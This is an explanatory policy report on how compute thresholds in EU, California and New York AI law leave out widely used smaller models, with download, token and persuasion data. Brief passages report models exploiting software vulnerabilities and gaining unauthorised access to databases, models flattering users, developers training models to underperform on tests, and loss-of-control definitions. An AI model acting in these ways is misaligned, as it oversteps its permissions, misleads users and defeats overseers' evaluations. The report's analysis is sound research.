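# Aggregate and correlated risk from widely deployed AI models below frontier thresholds

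## How compute thresholds select models for oversight

The aggregate risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the total expected harm from all its uses. It can be large even when each use is nearly harmless, if there are enough uses. Products that run on the same model, or on closely related models, may also fail together more often than they would by chance, which is called correlated failure. Both problems depend on how many people use a model, how many products share it and how many decisions people hand over to it. Neither obviously requires the model to be among the most powerful of its day.

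Laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York select models for close oversight mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above a set amount, called the compute threshold, these laws presume that a model needs extra scrutiny. Below it, the developer has lighter duties under these laws, or none. Lawmakers chose this approach because they believed the largest models pose the gravest risks. That view is plausible for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it is less clear that it applies to harms that grow with use.

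### What training compute measures

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through this arrangement and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A language model's data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations in this process. The common unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is in effect one addition or multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

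Developers can work out the total before they start, from the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per training token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the training algorithm works backwards to find how that parameter should change. Training a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is roughly a sixth of the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and less than a fiftieth of California's 10^26.

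Models with the same training compute can differ in size and in the amount of data they were trained on. A model with 80 billion parameters trained on 3.6 trillion tokens would have the same training compute as the example, but each answer would cost about ten times as much to produce because running costs grow with the number of parameters. A developer aiming for a mass market therefore has good reason to train a small model on a large amount of data.

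After this first long run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples, reward it for good answers and teach it to use tools. The EU and California both count this later computation towards their thresholds. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because developers repeat it many times for one pre-trained model, and partly because it was small when they wrote. It was usually about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. But they cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. For the example model, that is equivalent to 0.9 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, around or above the EU line. Larger models gain from the same techniques, so Heim and Koessler expect the ranking of models to change little. Small models still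 become more capable, so people will trust them with more.

### Base models, derivatives and open weights

Most companies that sell an AI product adapt a base model, which another developer has trained on broad data, instead of training their own from scratch. Statutes call base models "foundation models" or "general-purpose AI models". The adapted version is called a derivative model and can be made in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples. Quantization stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory, pruning deletes parameters that contribute little, and merging combines the parameters of two or more models. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that distillation and compression yield smaller models that inherit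 much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost.

How a threshold treats a model derived from another depends on which compute the rule counts. California's rule adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so a compressed copy of a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP still counts as a frontier model. A student model trained from scratch on a larger model's answers has its own, far smaller total. New York's law at first explicitly covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the provision. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a copy of a covered model as a new model only if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a "covered model derivative" otherwise.

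Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, cites Meta's Llama 3.3 as an open-weight model and OpenAI's GPT-4 as one that customers reach only through the company's interface. A company that serves every request itself can count its users and withdraw a faulty version, but neither is possible with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The report notes that developers of open models may not know what impact they have downstream. The 8-billion-parameter example takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes a parameter, so it fits on one high-end consumer graphics card.

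### The legal lines and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. The lower one comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), these guidelines treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Providers of all general-purpose models have duties covering documentation, transparency and copyright policy. The example model used seventeen times this much compute, so its developer would have these duties too.

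The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as a model "with systemic risk". The Act uses this phrase as a legal category, whereas in finance it means a threat to the working of a whole system. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its hardware. A provider may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on criteria that include its number of users. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler identified four models above 10^25 FLOP and thought there might be a handful more. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI had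 counted 33, from 12 developers, by June 2025.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount of compute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains one must publish a basic transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. "Large" frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, disclose summaries of their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from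 their own internal use of the models.

New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but as of December 2026 the state has already opened a portal where large developers must register, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The act generally requires incident reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law with the same threshold also takes effect in 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that it adds independent audits. None of the three state laws puts comparable duties on models below 10^26. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models but does not require it.

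The California statute also limits its reach through its definition of harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. New York's definition has the same structure, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. If a model gave slightly wrong medical advice to ten million people, the harm would fall outside both definitions however many of them fell ill, even if the model had taken 10^27 FLOP to train. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models, but this kind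 of harm would still fall outside the definitions.

### The case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures risk. They argue that no other available number does the first sorting as well.

Part of the argument for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Models that make fewer of these errors also tend to be better at real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone uses it to cause harm, or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Heim and Koessler add that people will use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, which makes its failures more serious. The argument for thresholds therefore already includes how widely a model is used, but it assumes that wider use follows from greater capability.

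Compute also has practical advantages. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a developer about to spend millions on a training run has already estimated it. A regulator can therefore impose duties before the model exists, such as protecting the weights from theft during training. The number of users, by comparison, is unknown until after release. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer has used without seeing its data or designs. Compute is also hard to game because, with a given algorithm, using less of it makes the model less capable. By contrast, a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while losing little other capability.

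Compute also tracks spending. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which Heim and Koessler admit is optimistic, a final training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and experiments. Universities and most start-ups stay well below these levels. Some critics would measure dangerous capabilities directly instead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) responds that without some prior filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that pose no realistic danger, and only the largest companies could afford it.

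Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds for triage. Regulators would use the threshold to pick the models that deserve their limited attention, evaluations would then show what those models can do, and the results would determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler point to similar filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only after a contaminant passes a set concentration, and the Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

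Evidence from 2026 partly supports the focus on capability. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The report presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. But that evidence will come almost entirely from developers above the threshold, so if smaller models cause a different kind of harm, it will be slow to show up there.

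### Where its defenders see the limits

Heim and Koessler regard all three links between compute and risk (compute to error, error to capability, capability to risk) as loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and abilities can appear in jumps. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope when they do. In a footnote, they concede that capable models attract heavier use but are also more accurate and more robust, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is stronger. This concession matters more for aggregate risk than anything in their main text. If people use two models equally often and the errors are equally serious, a weak model that errs five times in a thousand answers does more harm than a strong one that errs once.

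Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold a less reliable indicator of a model's capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two and a half years, so what took 10^25 FLOP in the middle of 2023 would have taken about 10^24 at the start of 2026. A regulator could lower the threshold to compensate, but it would then cover more and more small developers. Heim and Koessler see arguments for moving it in either direction.

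California's lawmakers have in effect chosen to follow the frontier. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it fits models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the threshold rises, a model that counts as frontier today will drop out of scope even though its abilities and users have not changed. One reason to raise it is the growing number of models it would cover. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with none when the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023. She would replace the threshold with a definition based on capabilities. Heim and Koessler object to such proposals because capability tests come too late to serve as a first filter and are easier to manipulate.

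Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute thresholds should not be used alone. They cite the problem of efficiency and a growing tendency to spend compute when a model answers questions instead of when it trains. They also object that training compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how models are distributed and adopted in the economy. This last objection would apply even if the scaling laws held perfectly.

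### Separate laws for separate harms

Maldonado argues that frontier law was never meant to deal with everyday harms and should not try. In her view, discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data arise from how people use a system, and should be left to laws on particular uses, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions. She says the EU's code of practice already confines systemic risk to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Adding other harms to the frontier category, she argues, would blur a regime meant for exceptional risks and burden developers whose models pose no exceptional danger. Transformer's article similarly argues that thresholds suit "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have, but are poorly suited to racial bias or non-consensual sexual imagery.

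Heim and Koessler agree that most rules on AI should not depend on training compute. They leave bias in hiring and education mainly to rules on applications, copyright and privacy to rules for all general-purpose models, and compensation for harm to ordinary liability law. This answers the complaint that compute thresholds ignore discrimination, but it works less well for harms that no single user of a model can notice. An employer can check its own hiring tool for bias, but it has no way of knowing that forty other employers are rejecting the same applicants because their tools share a base model. The case for keeping frontier law narrow largely takes for granted that the other rules cover such harms.

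### The argument against relying on thresholds alone

The opposing argument accepts that thresholds are useful for catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It holds that they leave a gap, and it needs four premises:

1. Some serious harms depend more on a model's reach, and on failures that many deployments share, than on top capability.
2. Much of that reach and sharing lies in models below the thresholds.
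3. Existing rules leave those harms largely unaddressed there.
4. Another form of oversight could address them at tolerable cost.

These assumptions can fail separately, and each failure calls for a different response. If the harms come mostly from models above the compute thresholds, regulators are already watching the right models and need only widen the list of duties. If consumer, employment and product law already deals with the harms, another layer of regulation would add cost with little benefit. If nobody can find an affordable way to oversee thousands of small models and their derivatives, the thresholds may still be the best a regulator can do, even though the harms may be real.

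California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. This leaves some room for the argument against relying on compute thresholds. But the finding concerns catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and the argument is mostly about slower and more dispersed harms.

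The sharpest factual disagreement is over which models people use most. Heim and Koessler expect people to gravitate to more capable models. If they are right, training compute would be a fair guide to how widely a model is used, and the second premise would be weak. But businesses also consider price, speed and whether they can run a model on their own machines, and small open-weight models often have the advantage on all three.

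## How widely models below the thresholds are used

Heim and Koessler expect people to gravitate to more capable models. This is hard to test directly because nobody has a complete record of who uses which model. The evidence comes from partial counts. Websites that host open-weight models count downloads, services that run models for customers count tokens, and some companies publish user totals for whole products. These counts do not all support the same conclusion.

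### Downloads of open-weight models

The main source of open-weight models is Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files for anyone to download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models there, excluding models that do not write text, such as image generators. It counted every request for a model's files as a download. For November 2023 to July 2025, it used historical figures from Hugging Face and removed abnormal spikes. For later months, Lambert and Brand recorded the running download totals themselves and did not filter the increases.

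By March 2026 these models had been downloaded 2.04 billion times, six times the total of a year earlier. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 942.1 million downloads and Meta's Llama for 476.0 million. Qwen had overtaken Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. That margin is half a percent and the filtering had changed just before, so the exact month means little. Qwen's lead of about two to one by March 2026 is harder to explain as noise.

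Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads across all the models that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, including their quantized versions, were downloaded 32.9 million times, compared with 32.8 million downloads for OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

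### Training compute of the most downloaded models

Comparing these models with the compute thresholds requires a rough idea of how much data each was trained on. A larger Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gives some indication. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This "mixture of experts" model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the compute formula. Dividing 4.8 × 10^24 by 6 × 22 billion gives about 36 trillion training tokens.

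The table below assumes the same 36 trillion tokens for each of the five most downloaded models on Lambert and Brand's lists, all small. That figure is probably too high for the older ones. For the three large models, the table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Downloads by 23 May 2026 | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million | 4 × 10^23 | 4% |
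| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 175 million | 3 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 million | 1.5 × 10^24 | 15% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 million | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11.7 million | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% |

The estimates for the small models would have to be badly wrong for those models to cross the thresholds. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the assumed amount. The clearest exception on Lambert and Brand's lists is Llama-3.1-405B, with 20.6 million downloads. It uses all its parameters for every token, so it would cross the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens. Even at 36 trillion, it would stay below the 10^26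 FLOP threshold used by California and New York.

If downloads are a fair measure of use, the second premise of the argument against relying on thresholds alone holds by a wide margin for open-weight models. But all eight models in the table exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, though Qwen3-0.6B only barely does, so their developers could still have the Act's lighter duties for general-purpose models.

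### Concentration and derivative models

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider set of models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models of every kind, with 2.2 billion downloads in total.

Downloads are highly concentrated. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most downloaded models of each week over five years, and only 2,875 distinct models appeared. They made up about a third of one percent of all models but received 49.6% of downloads. A regulator interested in open-weight models with wide reach would therefore have a few thousand candidates to consider, and far fewer at any one time.

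Half of all downloads in 2025 went to models with 406 million parameters or fewer, though a few very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion. Training a language model with 406 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. But the median reflects AI components in general more than the models people talk to, because many of these small models are not chatbots. Among the most popular models, only about a fifth of 2025 downloads went to text generators, and slightly more went to models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search.

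Derivative models accounted for about two fifths of downloads within the group of 2,875, with 21% going to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given further pre-training, and 4% to quantized copies. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from their original base. These shares cover only the most popular models and may differ for the rest. Organisations that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats, such as lmstudio-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

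In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped how such models descend from one another. They collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linked each derivative to its parent wherever the developer had logged one, and found 191,072 fine-tuning links. The family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 146 derivatives over five generations, and some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. A parent model's description is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions that are at least partly auto-generated.

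These family trees are incomplete because developers often do not log where a model came from. Laufer and colleagues also do not report what share of downloads the derivatives receive. The trees do show how hard it would be to find every descendant of a base model, for example if the base had a flaw that derivatives inherit. The most recent derivatives also come from a few base models. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026 started from a Qwen model, up from 1% in January 2024.

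### What download counts miss and inflate

Many downloads are automatic, because software projects often fetch a small model each time they test their code. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which repeatedly downloads an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone uses. According to Lambert and Brand, a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because of such testing and partly because the smaller model is cheaper to run. The comparison between the six small Qwen3 models and the six organisations therefore overstates the difference in actual use, by an unknown amount.

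Longpre and colleagues tried to exclude automated traffic by counting only downloads in the first year after a model's creation, reasoning that people move on to newer models while old test scripts keep running. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had 9.6% of these downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. Lambert and Brand, who do not limit repeat requests, found Qwen far ahead of DeepSeek. The studies cover different models and periods, but the reversal suggests that repeat requests explain part of Qwen's lead in Lambert and Brand's count.

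Download counts also miss a lot of use. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve millions of customers. Cloud providers do the same, and some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope. The counts can also overstate use, because a downloaded model may never be opened. Lambert and Brand argue that the counts still closely track other measures of use. This seems right for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but less so for the ranking of individual developers.

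### Token shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models, counts the tokens each model reads and writes. These counts measure use more directly than downloads do. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025.

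Among open-weight developers on OpenRouter, DeepSeek led with 14.37 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025, followed by Qwen with 5.59 trillion and Llama with 3.96 trillion. DeepSeek's popular models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so OpenRouter customers do seem to prefer capable models, much as Heim and Koessler expect. But these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 2025 models were trained with 4.0 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

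OpenRouter's data is also unrepresentative, because its customers pick a model for each request, while most people use whatever model a product gives them. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the data because it covers a limited selection of users and models and over-represents models that are hard to get elsewhere. Shares on OpenRouter also change very quickly. A model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025 accounted for 27.2% of open-model tokens by January 2026, without a comparable number of downloads. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of all OpenRouter tokens, according to the National Law Review.

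The OpenRouter study also found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on the platform. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, questions whether this means people are abandoning small models. People and companies can run small models on their own laptops and servers, and none of that use passes through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's data therefore almost certainly understate the use of small models, though download counts probably overstate it.

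### Which models serve mass-market products

ChatGPT's popularity is the best evidence against the second premise. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which is more than Qwen's total downloads by March of that year, and many of those downloads were automatic. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If the closed models behind popular products all exceed the thresholds, most everyday AI use already runs on models that regulators watch closely, and open-weight models are a minor part of the problem.

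But closed models are not necessarily large. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sell models in several sizes, and ChatGPT's user total does not show which model answered each person. Free chat services and search engines that write an answer above their results earn little from each question, so they have a reason to use a smaller model for routine questions and keep the largest for paying customers or difficult requests. This does not show what any company actually does.

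The training compute of these models is also mostly unknown. Epoch AI's table has an estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels it speculative. The table has no estimate for the cheaper GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It also has none for newer flagship models such as GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

Whether a widely used model falls below the threshold may depend on the law. GPT-5's estimated training compute of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York. If the estimate is roughly right and later training did not add much compute, a product could answer every user with full GPT-5 without using what California counts as a frontier model.

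A model that runs entirely on a phone has to fit in a few gigabytes of memory, which limits it to several billion parameters even after compression. If it was trained from scratch, its training compute would be far below 10^25 FLOP, for the same reason as the small Qwen models. However, a phone assistant may send harder questions to a data centre, and a compressed copy of a very large model would still count as a frontier model under California's rule.

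These figures cannot settle the second premise for hosted services in general. Settling it would require knowing, for each product, what share of requests each model answers and how much compute was used to train that model. The European Commission should learn some of the compute information, because providers must notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but a list of those models would not show how a company divides its users among them.

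### How frontier abilities reach smaller models

Smaller models are catching up with what larger ones could do a short time ago. One reason is distillation. DeepSeek, for example, used its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1, to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By May 2026, the Qwen model had 24.7 million downloads and R1 had 24.8 million. Better training methods and data also help, since developers can apply what they learned from one model to a smaller successor. Other groups then compress these smaller models so they run on ordinary hardware.

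Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to the National Law Review, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July the center found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model from about six months earlier. Developers can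 tune models to do well on public benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than the index suggests.

These figures describe the best open-weight models, which are large. They do not show how far behind a small model is. But two comparisons from Epoch AI's table suggest how little the thresholds separate models by ability once some time has passed:

- Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released in July 2025, scored 147.4 with a speculative 5.0 × 10^26, about 86 times as much compute.
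- Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that score in April 2025, which puts the smaller model about ten months behind. If it also saw 36 trillion tokens, it took about a thirtieth of the compute of GPT-4, which scored 126.0 in March 2023.

The margins of error are several points wide, so neither comparison proves that the models are equally good. But in the first comparison, a model below the EU's threshold roughly matched one that was probably above California's, and did so within seven months.

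### Whether frontier oversight gives advance warning

Defenders of thresholds can reply that diffusion is a reason to watch the frontier more closely. If small models acquire today's frontier abilities within a year, tests of today's largest models show what small ones will soon be able to do. Regulators could then prepare without inspecting thousands of small models now.

This works best for dangerous capabilities. If evaluators find that a frontier model can break into a type of industrial control system without help, they have good reason to expect that a downloadable model will be able to do the same some months later. Operators could use those months to repair the systems. The lag is 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, compared with 4 months on the general index, and is probably longer still for models small enough to run on a home computer.

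Even so, the interval leaves little time to make law. From 2027 California will review its definition of a frontier model once a year, so an ability could pass from closed models to downloadable ones between two reviews. Evaluation also takes some of that time. A warning also helps only if someone can act on it. The National Law Review reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two newest models within days of their release. Such an order could not remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

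The advance-warning argument is much weaker for harms that grow with use. Evaluations of frontier models mostly aim to measure what a model can do at its best, but these harms depend on how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. Small models also make mistakes that large ones avoid, so a regulator who tested GPT-5 on medical questions would learn little about how often a 2-billion-parameter model gets them wrong. Someone would have to test the small model itself and find out who was using it.

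## Aggregate risk from many small harms

A model's error rate and its number of users are two of the three figures needed to estimate its aggregate risk. The third is how bad each harm is:

aggregate risk = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of each harm

If people use a model for several purposes, such as homework and medical questions, its aggregate risk is the sum of this product across those purposes. As an example for a single use, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) multiplies a 1% chance of wrong medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000 to get an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. At 10,000 consultations a day, the expected cost would be $50 million a day. This assumes that every wrong answer leads to a claim, but the method is the same with a more realistic figure.

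A model that is safer per use can still do more harm in total if people use it much more often. Suppose people use a popular model 100 million times a year, and one use in a million causes harm. The expected total is 100 harms a year. If people use a specialist model 100,000 times a year, and one use in 10,000 causes harm of the same severity, the expected total is 10. The popular model is expected to do ten times as much harm, even though each use is one-hundredth as likely to cause it.

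A small chance of catastrophe can reverse this ranking. Suppose the specialist model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster as bad as a million ordinary harms. This adds 100 expected harms, for a total of 110, slightly more than the popular model's total. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the specialist model's total would be 20. The ranking changes at about 1 in 11,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

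### Correlated failure and single catastrophes

Aggregate risk exists even if every harm is independent. If each of the popular model's 100 million yearly uses had its own one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, most years would bring between 80 and 120 harms. If the model instead had a single hidden flaw, with a one-in-a-million chance each year of making all 100 million uses harmful, the expected number of harms would still be 100 a year, but almost every year would have none and a very rare year would have 100 million. Aggregate risk is the same in both cases. Correlated failure concerns how much harms occur together, as they do in the second case.

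Aggregate risk also differs from the risk of a single catastrophe. A catastrophe has a date and a cause that investigators can look for, but a hundred unrelated harms in different towns may never appear in an incident report. Such harms fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Why tests of single answers miss it

The simplest problem is that the harms are rare. An evaluator would have to check about 3 million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 answers would find nothing 99 times out of 100.

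Slight bias is harder still to catch, because each answer may be acceptable on its own. A chatbot might tend to give one more argument against a proposed tax than for it. If every argument were accurate, a reviewer who read one conversation would have no reason to object. But if 50 million voters used the chatbot and it changed one vote in 10,000, it would change 5,000 votes. Random errors in opposite directions would mostly cancel out, but the effects of a consistent bias add up because they favor the same side.

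Larger models are not necessarily less politically biased. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites 2024 research that found a similar left-leaning bias in larger models. User ratings may not reveal such biases. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a study in *Science* found that 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". Training a model on such users' ratings would make the flattery worse.

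Some effects also appear only after repeated use. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people made a series of judgements about emotion alongside a biased AI system that they believed was another person. The participants' rate of biased responses rose from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last. Testing the system's individual answers would have revealed its bias, but not how much of that bias people would adopt.

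### Persuasion by small models

Measuring persuasion requires human subjects. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25,982 American adults. The researchers preregistered it, meaning they fixed the main analysis in advance. They had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten policy issues, such as immigration and healthcare. Each participant read either a message from a model, a message from a human writer, or no message, and then reported their own view.

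In one experiment, a message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than the frontier models tested, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and did about as well as the human writers. Its training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

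In the main analysis, a tenfold increase in parameters still added about 2.9 points, so not every small model matches the largest. But a curve that flattens out fitted the results somewhat better, and it predicted a gain of less than one point for a model ten times larger than the assumed size of the frontier models. This is probably because a persuasive message mainly has to be coherent and on topic, which the frontier models already managed every time. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main result.

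Conversation gives a model more chances to answer doubts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. A tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points to a model's effect on opinion. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, moved opinion by about 6 points. When the researchers had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive, the effect rose to about 9 points, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

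However, a version of GPT-4o, which probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, picked the small model's replies. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can write highly persuasive replies, but not that it can reliably choose them. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people with newer frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first of its four studies, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and messages of about 51 words, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received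 extra coaching. In another study, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

These experiments did not test small models, so they cannot show how much of the advantage depends on training compute. Small models can also write long replies quickly, but they may know fewer relevant facts. If the best current models shift opinion by 13 points and a small model shifts it by 6, the small model would still produce a larger total shift if it had ten times as many conversations.

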